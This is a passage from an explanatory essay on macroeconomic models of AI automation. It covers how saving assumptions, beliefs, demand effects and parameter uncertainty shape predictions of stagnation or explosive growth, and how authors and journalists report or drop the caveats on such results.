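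EconoTimes doesn't say what period the two growth rates cover, which matters because over ten years, growth of 11.7% would triple the economy, while growth of 2.2% would enlarge it by about a quarter. The yield gives some indication of how long the faster growth could last. With θ = 1 and impatience of 2%, a return of 13.6% goes with consumption growth of 11.6%, so output could keep growing at nearly 11.7% for as long as the return stayed that high. With θ = 2, consumption would grow by only 5.8%, so output could grow by 11.7% only while households saved an ever larger share of it, which can't continue for long.

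The ten-year real yield on US Treasury bonds was 2.77% on 20 October 2026. The model starts from a much higher yield, so the two levels aren't comparable. But if investors expected a jump of 8.5 percentage points in five years, half the life of a ten-year loan would fall after the jump, and the yield should already have risen by about four points. Bond prices therefore suggest that investors don't expect such a shock soon.

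The gains in the model go to people who own capital. Hand-to-mouth households lose the equivalent of between two fifths and two thirds of their consumption. Fernández-Villaverde estimates that keeping their consumption on trend for a time would cost at most a fifth of GDP. Taxing capital owners to fund this could slow growth if they saved less to pay the tax, because investment would fall, but investment would be unchanged if they consumed less instead.

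Both saving assumptions are extreme. Households that still saved 23% at a real yield of 13.6% would be passing up very high returns, and households that chose optimally would have to understand the shock as soon as it arrived. Growth could fall anywhere between the two results, a wide range that includes the 4 to 5% Moll and Imas suggest as a baseline.

More saving also helps less if new machines make old ones worthless. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) studies households that can't fully insure themselves against bad luck. In its optimistic case, productivity rises enough for households to save more, and capital, output and consumption all increase. This case lowers the parameter for capital that automation makes obsolete from 0.25 to 0.02. The return on investment falls as capital accumulates, so a high return at the start of an automation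 boom may not last.

### When automation can pay for itself

Edhan and Hellman define breakaway as occurring when the owners of machines save enough to cover the investment that automation requires, including replacing worn-out equipment and automating further tasks. The surplus is the owners' saving minus this investment.

Their production function gives a simple formula if capital earns half of output and the elasticity of substitution between human labour L and artificial labour Λ is 2:

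Y = √K·[(1 − α)√L + α√Λ],

where α is the automated share of tasks. Suppose L = 1, Λ = 4 and K = 16. Owners save 30% of their income and workers save 15%. Both kinds of equipment depreciate by 5% a year, so replacing them costs 1.0. Automating another fixed slice of all tasks each year costs 0.1/(1 − α), which rises as fewer tasks remain.

| Automated share α | Output | Workers' income | Owners' saving | Investment required | Surplus |
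|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 1.13 | −0.17 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.20 | +0.30 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 0.4 | 2.04 | 1.50 | +0.54 |
| 95% | 7.8 | 0.1 | 2.31 | 3.00 | −0.69 |

At 20% automation, owners can't pay for everything, but workers' saving of 0.24 covers the gap. Breakaway occurs just above 30% automation, when people still do most tasks. If a bad year or a tax reduced workers' saving before then, automation could stall for lack of money even though the technology worked.

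The surplus disappears again at 92%, because the last tasks are so expensive to automate. Workers' saving can no longer make up the difference, since they earn almost nothing. The example then fails Edhan and Hellman's test for lasting breakaway, because the extra saving from another step of automation no longer covers the extra cost. It would pass if automation slowed down, with machines taking over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year. The cost would then stay at 0.1, and the surplus would keep growing once automation had passed 28%. Edhan and Hellman allow for such a slowdown.

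If Λ were 0.81 instead of 4, automating another tenth of all tasks would lower output by 0.04 but still raise owners' income by 0.16. Adding artificial labour also always increases owners' saving, but its effect on workers' total income depends on the elasticity of substitution. Their income is unchanged in this example, but would fall if the elasticity were above 2.

Edhan and Hellman also let an investor choose how much to rely on workers' saving. The investor can do best by starting to reduce this reliance while workers' money is still worth using, because the investor foresees that workers' income will shrink and because changing the source of finance quickly is costly.

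In the breakaway calculation, each type of income has a fixed saving rate, so the jump in yields that Fernández-Villaverde finds would not affect saving. If owners saved more in response to high returns, they would reach breakaway earlier, but they might never reach it if they spent most of their income.

### When lower wages shrink the capital stock

In an overlapping-generations model, people work when young, save part of their wages and live on their savings when old. The old own the capital and don't leave it to anyone. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff used such a model in 2012 to argue that machines that replace workers can reduce later investment, because displaced workers have less income to save.

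A small example shows how output can fall. Each period is one generation, about 35 years, during which machines wear out completely. There is one unit of labour, and machines can initially do half of all tasks. With productivity of 10, output is 20√K, where K is the number of machines. Young workers earn half of output and save 40% of their wages. With 16 machines, output is 80 and wages are 40, so young workers save 16, exactly enough to replace the machines for the next generation.

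Suppose machines can now do every task as well as people. Output becomes 10(K + 1), which is 170 with the existing machines. The wage drops from 40 to 10, because a worker can earn no more than a machine. The old receive 160 and spend it all, while the young save only 4. One generation later there are 4 machines, and output is 50, well below its level before automation.

The result reverses if parents care about their descendants and leave them money, so that families plan as though they lived forever. Suppose such a family has θ = 1 and discounts each generation's utility to 40% of the previous one's, a discount rate of 2.6% a year. Before full automation, it would also choose 16 machines.

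| | Before | Full automation arrives | One generation later | Two generations later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output if only young workers save | 80 | 170 | 50 | 50 |
| Output if families plan forever | 80 | 170 | 683 | 2,737 |

In both economies, each machine's output over a generation rises from 2.5 to 10. The family that plans forever reinvests much of this income, and its consumption then quadruples every generation, or grows by about 4% a year. In the other economy, the income goes to retired people, who have no reason to save it. The young would like to earn the high return, but they can save at most their wage of 10, and they would have to save 70% of it to keep output at 80.

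Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, get a similar decline from the accumulation of software. High-tech workers either write code, which is combined with capital to produce goods, or provide personal services alongside other workers. If code starts to last longer, it becomes more valuable, so coders' wages, saving and investment all rise. But the old code then competes with new code, so demand for coders drops, wages fall and young people save less. Output can end up lower than it was before code became longer-lasting.

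Alex Imas's essay *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes a simulation by Benzell and colleagues in which the young save 20% of their income and the share of code that survives from one generation to the next rises from zero to 70%. National income rises by 7.8% and later falls to 4.2% below its starting level. Capital falls by 65% and wages by 25%. When the young save 85%, the same increase in code survival leaves people permanently better off. Benzell and colleagues add that a decline is also less likely if software and hardware can easily replace each other.

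They state that their result requires generations that do not save for their descendants. If families were altruistic, a shortage of capital would raise interest rates and immediately increase saving. They consider the evidence against such altruism very strong. That evidence is less decisive for an automated economy, in which a small number of very wealthy people may do most of the saving. The model requires owners to consume their capital before they die, whatever the reason. If owners keep or bequeath it, even out of habit, capital need not shrink.

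Imas considers a long-run decline unlikely for another reason. Each period lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have plenty of time to respond. They could save on behalf of the young through a public investment fund. Benzell and colleagues find that carefully designed redistribution can also prevent the decline.

Whether output reaches infinity at a finite date can also depend on who saves. The proof in *Data-Driven Automation* requires the saving rate to stay above a positive floor. Wages are constant in that model, so if only young workers saved, investment could never exceed a fixed amount and depreciation would limit the capital stock. Data would still accumulate, but output would grow only as a power of time. With the paper's value of ν = 0.2, output would be roughly proportional to t^(1/4), so each doubling would take fifteen times as long as the economy had already existed. The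 same technology would therefore produce near-stagnation instead of explosive growth if retired workers, rather than long-lived families, owned the capital.

### Several steady states and the role of beliefs

So far, each set of assumptions has led to one outcome. A model has multiple equilibria if several outcomes are consistent with the same technology, preferences and starting point. Suppose a robot factory earns 8% a year if most other firms build one too, because suppliers and trained technicians are then easy to find, and 2% if they don't. Other investments earn 5%. If every firm expects the others to build, they all build and earn 8%, but if every firm expects the others to hold back, they all invest elsewhere, since 5% is better than 2%. Economists call such beliefs self-fulfilling, because acting on them makes them true.

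Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, asks whether high stock prices for AI companies could work in a similar way. Workers in this model own nothing and consume their wages. Capital owners value wealth for its own sake, so as they get richer they accept a lower return on it. In a steady state, the yearly income from a unit of capital must cover depreciation and the return that owners require. When the price of capital is close to one, this condition is

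income per unit of capital = δ + ρ/(1 + mK),

where m is the strength of the desire for wealth.

As capital accumulates, income per unit of capital at first falls, as in the Solow model. Once capital is plentiful enough, firms put some of it into AI that does the work of people. Labour, including this AI, then grows together with conventional capital, and income per unit of capital stops falling. Later the economy runs out of electricity, data or some other requirement for AI, and diminishing returns resume.

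In a numerical example, depreciation is 5%, impatience is 8% and m = 0.06. Income per unit of capital falls to 10% by K = 4 and stays there until K = 20. Owners require exactly 10% when K = 10, so there is a steady state at that point. There is another at K = 2.9, before firms adopt AI, and a third at K = 68.

| | Low steady state | Threshold | High steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (low state = 1) | 1 | 3.5 | 24 |
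| Net return on capital | 6.8% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Wage (low state = 1) | 1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Workers' share of income | 50% | 29% | 17% |

Workers earn more in the high state despite their smaller share, because each works with much more conventional capital. If owners had no special desire for wealth (m = 0), they would always require 13%, and only one steady state would remain, at K = 2.4, however good the AI was.

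Although there are several steady states, each starting level of capital has only one equilibrium path. The middle steady state is locally unstable. An economy that starts with less capital than this threshold returns to the low state if investors price capital correctly, and an economy that starts with more continues to the high state. Caballero shows that any price high enough to start a boom from the low state would either eventually leave owners with nothing to consume or violate the transversality condition.

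The economy can still reach the high state if investors are too optimistic for long enough. Optimism raises the price of capital, which speeds up investment. In the example, investors in the low state must believe that capital earns at least 1.8 percentage points a year more than it does. The overestimate needed begins to shrink once capital passes K = 4 and is zero at K = 10, where the economy can reach the high state with correct prices.

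Whether the boom succeeds depends on how quickly investors learn. In the model, an initial error x₀ shrinks to x₀/(1 + ht) after t years, where h measures the speed of learning. Suppose investors start 4 points too optimistic. With h = 0.1, the error is still 1.3 points after 20 years, and the boom continues if capital has nearly doubled by then. With h = 0.3, the error drops to 1.8 points after four years, by which time capital must already have grown by 40%. If investors correct their error before capital has grown enough, investment collapses and the economy returns to the low state. If capital grows enough first, stock prices still fall when investors learn the truth, but the data centres and the higher wages remain.

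Self-fulfilling beliefs have a smaller role in Caballero's July revision than in his January 2026 draft. The January draft described the boom as a rational but fragile equilibrium that lasts only while investors' beliefs remain coordinated. In the July revision, investors are mistakenly optimistic, and later evidence does not confirm their optimism. This makes the model a weaker defence of current AI valuations. In the January draft, investors could be right to pay high prices as long as others did, whereas in the July revision they overpay, and the benefit goes partly to workers.

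The model also helps reconcile opposite predictions about interest rates. Rates rise during the boom, when firms compete for saving, but end up lower than they started once owners are very rich. Fernández-Villaverde's jump in yields at the start of automation is consistent with this pattern.

Caballero's figures are illustrations, so they don't show whether the world economy has a high steady state or how far away it is. The argument depends on people saving a larger share as they get richer. *What explains the decline in r∗?*, a summary of research from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, finds that high-income households in the United States save much more than others born in the same years, and that their rising share of income has coincided with falling interest rates. This supports the claim that moving income towards the rich increases saving, but it is weaker evidence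 that owners who are already rich would accept ever lower returns as their wealth grew another twentyfold.

### Whether automation destroys its own demand

A popular argument is that automation must eventually become self-defeating, because workers without wages can't buy what machines produce. Imas tests this argument by imagining an island with 100 workers and 10 capital owners. The workers catch fish and harvest coconuts, and they spend all their wages. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and may be better off, since fish are now cheap. When machines take over the groves as well, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners still want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

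Even on the island, lack of demand can't fully explain a collapse in output, because the workers could still fish and harvest for themselves with the old nets and ladders, and trade with each other. Output would collapse only if the owners also controlled the sea and the groves, or if the old tools had disappeared.

In Imas's numerical version, workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. Together, they spend 62 cents of each extra dollar, plus 38 a year regardless of income. Output equals spending, so it is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. Automation then lowers the workers' share to 5%, so together they spend only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Cheaper goods raise the fixed part of spending to 40. Output becomes 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52, a fall of 48%.

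With these numbers, labour's share doesn't have to fall far for output to shrink, although Imas stresses that it would have to fall a long way. If the fixed part of spending rises only to 40, output falls as soon as the workers' share drops below 57%. The example produces a slump so easily because the money that owners don't spend disappears.

In the growth models of the earlier sections, that money pays for new machines. Imas therefore adds investment, which initially takes 15% of output. To keep output at 100 after automation, investment would have to exceed 50% of output, which Imas considers unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Otherwise output falls to about 37. Yet the rough calculation above gave growth of 11.7% at the same saving rate, 53%. Such a high saving rate could therefore fund very fast growth or cause a deep slump, depending on whether firms want to invest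 the savings.

Their willingness depends on the return on new machines. In a slump, the interest rate would have to fall to persuade firms to invest enough, but it may reach a floor, since people can hold cash instead of lending at a very negative rate. In Fernández-Villaverde's simulation, automation makes new machines so productive that the yield rises to 13.6%, far above any such floor. Demand would therefore collapse only if automation took away wages without making further investment profitable. That could happen if owners had all the goods they would ever want, because nobody would then need more machines.

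People have not behaved that way so far. Imas notes that they have kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and international travel. He concludes that AI probably won't make the economy shrink, though weak demand could keep growth towards the lower end of forecasts. The blog Marginal Revolution (2026) argues that rapid progress would solve the problem by offering "incredible things you can spend your money on". That would give satiated owners a reason to spend, but workers with no income still couldn't buy the new goods.

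In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) give a more careful version of the argument, which doesn't rely on satiation. Several identical firms sell to a market that includes their own workers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings on wages, but the loss of that worker's spending is shared by all the firms. With ten firms, each bears only a tenth of the loss of demand it causes.

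Suppose AI does a task for 30% of the wage, so the firm saves 0.7 of a wage. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and replace 30% of any wages they lose, so each layoff reduces the industry's sales by 0.35 of a wage. Suppose also that the cost of integrating AI into the next task, measured in wages, equals the share of tasks already automated. Firms acting together would stop at 35% automation, where the integration cost equals 0.7 − 0.35. Two competing firms would each automate 52.5% of tasks, and a very large number of competitors would each automate 70%. At 70% automation, profits are no higher than if no firm had automated anything.

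Each firm's best level of automation is the same whatever its rivals do, so this equilibrium is unique and doesn't depend on pessimistic beliefs. Better communication or foresight would not change it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task, equal to the damage the firm does to its rivals, reduces automation to the level that is best for the firms as a group. A universal basic income would support workers but leave the incentive to automate unchanged.

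The basic model can't show that automation reduces output, because every task yields one unit whether a person or a machine does it, and weak demand lowers only the price. The calculation counts the resulting loss of profits and wages, but not the benefit to people who pay less for the product. The model also assumes that wages are fixed and that owners spend none of their income on the industry's products. The second assumption may be reasonable for a single industry, whose owners buy most things elsewhere. In the economy as a whole, owners either spend their income on some industry's products or new machines, or hold it as idle savings, and only idle savings reduce total demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax these assumptions in extensions and still find that firms automate too much, but this is a much weaker conclusion than economic collapse.

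If integrating AI costs nothing, their most extreme case, in which firms replace everyone although all firms would gain from restraint, also requires the lost sales per layoff to exceed the savings. Otherwise, firms acting together would automate every task too. In the example, the savings are twice the lost sales. If AI itself became free, a firm would save the whole wage, which is at least as much as the worker could have spent, so restraint could no longer raise profits.

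Governments and central banks can also act when demand is weak. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study an economy in which AI raises potential output but shifts income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn. The economy may enter a slump if policy doesn't respond. The central bank can turn the slump into a boom by lowering interest rates, although in the short run AI makes it harder to combine high employment with low inflation. A lasting collapse therefore also requires that the central bank can't or won't lower rates far enough and that the government doesn't replace the lost spending.

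## How authors report what they do not know

In growth models, the same automation can lead to stagnation, a modest boom or explosive growth, depending on what an economist assumes about saving, tasks and research. Any such result is uncertain in four separate ways. The proof may be wrong, the parameter values may be wrong, the model may have the wrong structure, and a computed solution may not be the only one. Reducing one of these uncertainties rarely reduces the others. For example, neither a correct proof nor a careful parameter estimate shows that the model has the right structure.

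### Whether the proof is right

A theorem states the conditions under which its conclusion holds but attaches no probability to it. If the proof is correct, the conclusion holds in every economy that meets those conditions. Few readers check the proof, though, and the faulty argument that Aghion and colleagues gave for the condition γ > 1 stood for about six years before Trammell corrected it. An error in a proof leaves the result unsupported but doesn't show that it is false, and in this case the theorem was true.

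Authors sometimes publish conclusions before the mathematics behind them. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), labelled a "rough research note", explains in words when AI progress would speed up. It relies on derivations by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden that were still forthcoming, so readers in 2025 could judge only whether the argument was plausible. Halperin and Houlden published a model of feedback loops in AI progress with Davidson and Korinek in 2026.

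Even a correct proof supports a forecast only if its conditions hold. The γ theorem requires the saving rate and the exponents to stay constant throughout the explosion, and no proof can show that they would in a real economy.

### What the parameters are

One doubtful number can decide a result. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask when an economy that can build AI workers would grow by more than 30% a year without any technical progress. With a saving rate of s, it does so if an AI system that replaces one worker costs at most

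$150,000 · s^(10/7).

They estimate the cost at $15,000, from hardware prices at the time and a best guess of how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, the economy needs an ordinary saving rate of 20% to grow at 30%. If the true cost is $30,000, the required saving rate is 32%. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as they assume, the required rate is 100%, so growth above 30% is impossible in this calculation.

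Authors can use scenarios to handle parameters that nobody can estimate yet. In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published three scenarios for the United States. Korinek and colleagues write that these are not predictions and that "we attach no probabilities to them".

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
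| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The table gives estimates of how high growth will be if AI spreads to a given extent. It gives no reason to think that the middle column is the most likely, or that the actual outcome will fall between the outer two.

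The scenarios also hold some uncertain parameters fixed. One is the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock rises when its rental price rises by 1%. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3, describe it as "neither measured nor a dimension of the scenarios", and rerun the extreme scenario with other values.

| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage compared with no AI |
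|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21% | −9% |
| 3 | +32% | +10% |
| 6 | +37% | +18% |
| unlimited | +43% | +30% |

The GDP gain varies by a factor of two but is always large, whereas even the sign of the wage effect depends on this one number. For people in cognitive jobs, how fast wages adjust matters just as much. If their wages adjust immediately, they fall 42% below the path without AI, and the group's unemployment rate is 2.6%. If their wages adjust very slowly, they end up 3% above that path, but unemployment is 24%.

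Such tests change one parameter at a time, so they can miss combinations with bad outcomes. In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption of work and a capital supply elasticity of 1. GDP still rises by 7.2%, but compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84% of the gain.

Readers can easily mistake a range of results for a probability distribution. The Institute also surveyed American adults about AI and ran each person's answers through the model. The middle half of the implied GDP gains runs from 3% to 19%. This range measures how much the respondents disagree, and they could all be wrong even if they agreed closely. In *Efficiency vs Capability*, 49% of simulations produce an explosion, but this is the probability of an explosion only if the input ranges reflect how likely the values in them are.

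In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Erhan Bayraktar calculates whether slightly more automation would now raise or lower an index of household consumption and the wages of exposed workers. Per dollar of AI profits, the index gains 0.016 from shareholders' spending and 0.005 from higher wages in general, and loses 0.025 from lower wages for exposed workers, for a total of −0.004. The first number is based on data on share ownership and spending, but the other two are assumptions. Varying them moves the total between −0.019 and +0.016. Bayraktar calls these figures "calibration uncertainty bands" and warns that they are not confidence intervals, which would require a statistical sample. The bands show that the total could be positive or negative, but not how likely either is.

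### Why a single date misleads near a threshold

In the one-variable model, output becomes infinite after 1/(h·g₀) years, where h measures how strongly growth feeds on itself and g₀ is today's growth rate. If growth is 3% today, this takes 83 years with h = 0.4 and 167 years with h = 0.2, and it never happens with h = 0. If h is estimated at 0.2 ± 0.2, the date of the blow-up therefore has no finite upper bound.

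A symmetric error in h does not produce a symmetric error in the blow-up date. Raising h by 0.2 brings the blow-up forward by 84 years, while lowering h by 0.2 prevents it. Suppose the uncertainty about h is normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Chance that the blow-up has happened | Years from now |
|---|---|
| 10% | 73 |
| 25% | 100 |
| 50% | 167 |
| 75% | 512 |
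| 84% | no finite date |

The best single estimate of the time until blow-up is 167 years, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it happens within 73 years and a one-in-six chance that it never happens. There is no finite average, even if we exclude the cases with no blow-up, because values of h just above zero give enormous times that dominate the average. An author can still report the median and the chance that blow-up never happens.

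A single date is informative when the estimate is several standard errors from zero. If the standard error were 0.05 instead of 0.2, moving the estimate two standard errors either way would give a range of 111 to 333 years.

More data on growth would improve estimates of h only slowly. After ten years, growth would be 3.0% if h is zero, 3.2% if h is 0.2 and 3.4% if h is 0.4, and an ordinary recession changes growth by more than these differences. The same problem applies to fast-growing technologies on a shorter timescale. If AI software improves at a continuous rate of 110% a year, there is no singularity if h is zero, but there is one after 4.5 years if h is 0.2 and after 2.3 years if h is 0.4. The simulated singularity within six years is subject to the same uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by giving no date and reporting how far their estimate of 9% is from the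 threshold of 15%.

### Whether the model has the right structure

Some simulators let readers choose the parameters. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built *GATE* (2025), an online model that links spending on chips and AI research to automation and growth. Users can set, for example, how easily tasks replace one another, how costly it is to expand chip production quickly, and how much computing power full automation requires. Changing these settings shows much more clearly than a few fixed scenarios which assumptions matter.

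Epoch AI distinguishes uncertainty about its model's parameters from the model's structural simplifications, and warns that varying the parameters can't fully address the simplifications. In the model, for example, workers who lose their tasks either move to other tasks without friction or leave the labour force for good.

The most important simplification in *GATE* is that AI improves chips and software but does not speed up research in the rest of the economy. Epoch AI explains that including that speedup would cause a finite-time blow-up for many parameter values, making a household's best plan hard to calculate. A user who tries many settings and sees no blow-up has therefore learned nothing about how likely one is. Epoch AI acknowledges that the omission may make the model's growth estimates too low.

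*GATE* has an optional setting in which investors don't know how much computing power automation will need and revise their beliefs as they see results. The setting shows how this uncertainty affects investment, but it doesn't reflect Epoch AI's own doubts about the equations.

The Anthropic Institute's model has a similar restriction. Korinek and colleagues state that it can't generate a singularity, because research does not automate further tasks. Any gains from AI improving itself must enter through the assumed productivity of AI. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, a figure they call a likely lower bound. Several outside economists read a draft, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms that remain open. More than one reviewer thought the model may underestimate how much AI could accelerate technology,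 while some felt the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

Korinek and colleagues also note in a footnote that their model has no consumption rule linking the return on capital to growth. They expect to add one and say that it could raise the return substantially. In the extreme scenario, growth rises from 2% to 15.4%, but the net return on capital rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%. If consumption grew as fast as output and θ were 1, the rule would require a return of about 20%. Fernández-Villaverde gets growth of 11.7% or 2.2% with the same technology, depending on how the model treats saving.

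Surveys suggest that the choice of model also changes what people seem to believe. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, the median member of the public, the median economist and the median employee of an AI company all expect GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. When the Anthropic Institute asked the public about AI's abilities and used its model to calculate the consequences, the median result was 5.3% growth in 2030. The two surveys differ in their samples and in the growth they measure, so the gap isn't exact. Either people underestimate the growth their own views of AI imply, or they expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

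Testing a model's structure requires data that could have contradicted it. Bayraktar applies the automation index to past episodes, such as electrification and computerisation, and reports that it never has the wrong sign. But Bayraktar chose the inputs for the older episodes based on what historians already believed about them, so agreement was almost guaranteed. *GATE* can't yet be tested against financial markets because it has no interest rates or wages. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to build a version with markets, since prices reflect expectations and could expose errors early.

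### Whether a computed solution is the only one

A program can find prices at which all markets clear without ruling out other solutions. The earlier example based on Caballero's model has steady states at 2.9, 10 and 68 units of capital, so a program that searched only between 1 and 5 units would find the first and miss the other two.

Bayraktar models a stationary economy, so there is no growth explosion. Households differ in wealth, which the program limits to 31 levels, and in skill, which it limits to two. An appendix proves that an equilibrium exists on this finite grid and is unique under further conditions. Bayraktar adds that this is "not a global uniqueness theorem" for the full economy, in which wealth can take any value.

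The argument has two steps.

1. **The capital market.** For a given level of automation, suppose that households supply too little capital at a low interest rate and too much at a high one. If the gap changes continuously, some rate in between clears the market. The rate is unique if the gap always moves in the same direction as the rate rises.

2. **The level of automation.** With no automation, firms gain 0.59 from a little more, after costs. At an automation level of 0.90, they lose 0.25. The gain must therefore be zero somewhere in between, and the program finds this point between 0.510 and 0.525. It is the only one if the gain falls all the way.

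Bayraktar checks the slope in the second step at every level of automation on the grid and finds that it is always negative. The paper's table of checks has no matching entry for the capital market. The condition for that market is not guaranteed to hold, because θ is 2 in this model and households with θ above one may save less when the return rises. If firms' gain from automation did not fall fast enough, for instance because AI is more useful once a whole organisation has adopted it, the model could have several equilibria with different levels of automation. Bayraktar says an author should then report all of them.

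The table also shows that supply and demand for goods match to within one part in ten million. This confirms that the program solved its equations accurately, but it does not test whether they are the right equations.

Authors can also choose parameter values to make a model solvable. Bayraktar sets impatience at 0.15, far above the usual few percent a year, because at much lower values households would save until they reached the top of the wealth grid. Bayraktar describes the value as a numerical choice, not an estimate of how impatient people are.

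The Anthropic Institute's model has a unique equilibrium because it is simple. The program solves 44 equations for each month, mostly one after another. The equation that clears the capital market has one unknown and is monotonic, so it has one solution. Nobody in the model chooses saving by looking ahead, so beliefs about the future can't be self-fulfilling. Adding the consumption rule would make the model more realistic, but the program would have to find a saddle path and rule out others.

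*GATE* avoids the question differently, by calculating the best plan for a single planner who controls all investment. Even if that plan is unique, competing firms and households might reach any of several outcomes, or only outcomes that don't resemble the plan.

### When authors give probabilities

Forethought's note gives subjective probabilities that progress would accelerate once AI has fully automated the work of improving AI. The probability is about 50% for better software alone, 65% for better chip designs alone, and 80% for AI and robots that build more chips. It is 75% for software and chip designs together and 90% for all three.

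These figures assume that the work is fully automated, and they describe "technological likelihood only". Forethought expects the overall odds to be lower, because regulation and other human obstacles could slow progress. For example, if full automation had a 60% chance of happening by some date, the 90% would fall to 54%, before accounting for these obstacles.

The software figure can be compared with the evidence behind it, where the test is again whether software doubles more than once when cumulative research effort doubles. One range the paper cites for the number of doublings, 0.5 to 2, has a geometric midpoint of one, which fits a probability of 50%. Another runs from 0.4 to 3.6 with a central value of 1.2, which would suggest about 60%. That difference is small for a rough judgement, but the values in the second range have very different consequences. If twice as many researchers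 produce ideas twice as fast, and software is improving by 110% a year, progress slows down at a value of 0.4, but a value of 1.2 leads to a blow-up in about five and a half years and 3.6 leads to one in fifteen months.

The loops also aren't independent. If they were, the chance that software or chip design would be enough on its own would be 82.5%, above the 75% Forethought gives for the two combined. Forethought notes that if greater intelligence adds little to research, all the loops are weak.

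Older forecasts show how much such numbers can depend on method. David Roodman's 2020 model treats world output as a process with random shocks and produces a distribution of dates for growth above 30% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports its results as a 10% chance by 2033, 50% by 2044 and 90% by 2063. A table in the same report gives 2034, 2043 and 2065. A distribution is much more informative than one date, but this one assumes that Roodman's model is correct.

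Davidson changed Roodman's model so that fast or slow growth in one period carried over to the next and recent data counted for more than ancient data. The median date for explosive growth moved from 2044 to 2093, and in 15% of cases explosive growth never came. Roodman's version had put the chance of explosive growth by 2063 at 90%. The 49-year shift in the median is longer than the 30 years between the 10% and 90% dates in that version. Davidson doesn't take the exact dates seriously, and neither version corrects for the fact that higher output no longer leads to more people.

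Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. This comes mainly from multiplying a 45% chance of AI that can do any remote job by 2080 by a 60% chance that such AI would cause explosive growth. Davidson added that the estimate "might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%" on a different day, and claimed only that the probability was above 10%. The 45% dates from June 2021, before ChatGPT, so the 30% estimate is now of historical interest. Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at "about even", and warned that any such estimate requires applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

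Asking more experts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Davidson discusses a 2018 survey whose answers fit a normal distribution, with average growth per person of 2.06% a year and a standard deviation of 1.12%. Growth of 30% is 25 standard deviations above that average, which makes it practically impossible under that distribution. But the researchers didn't ask about explosive growth or request any estimate more extreme than the 90th percentile, so the near-certainty came from the shape of the curve.

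Experts on AI may have the opposite bias. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that Ben Moll thinks AI insiders predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy.

### What happens to the caveats

Korinek and colleagues say in their introduction that the scenarios are not predictions and have no probabilities attached. The abstract leaves out both statements, though it presents the scenarios as illustrations. Nolan wrote in Fortune that Anthropic wasn't calling any scenario more likely than the others, and quoted its list of omitted forces. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) mentioned that the scenarios exclude recessions, robots and catastrophic risks, but not that they have no probabilities. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could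 do by 2030* described three sets of assumptions, but its headline gave the extreme scenario's 32% gain as the result.

The assumptions also changed between the paper, Anthropic's website and Nolan's article. In the paper's extreme scenario, AI can do about 80% of cognitive work by 2030 and actually does about 48%, nine tenths of that without a person. On the website, AI is better than people at "the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks" and does "nearly all of them autonomously". In the article, it outperforms people at "nearly every knowledge-work task" and "does almost all of it autonomously". A reader of the article would conclude that growth of 15% requires AI to do almost all knowledge work, although about half is enough in the model.

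Researchers make similar mistakes with each other's work. Erdil and Besiroglu describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on the development of advanced AI. In Davidson's report, 30% is the overall probability and the conditional probability is about 60%, so their description understates the conditional estimate by about half.

### Questions to ask about a result

1. What does "explosive" mean here? It could mean growth above 30% a year, growth that keeps rising, or infinite output at a finite date.
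2. What has to happen first? A probability that assumes full automation needs multiplying by the probability of full automation.
3. Could the model have given the opposite answer? If its equations exclude a blow-up, or guarantee one, the result only repeats an assumption.
4. How far is the estimate from the threshold, compared with its likely error? If the two are similar, ask for the chance of "never" along with the date.
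5. Where does the range come from? It may reflect a statistical sample, a spread of opinions or an author's choice of cases, and only a sample can give a confidence interval.
6. Did anyone look for a second solution? A proof of uniqueness is best, but starting the program from many different guesses is also useful.
7. What would count against the result before the predicted date? In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, so ordinary growth until then would not rule out the extreme one. Data on how many tasks AI performs, and how much time it saves, could do so sooner.
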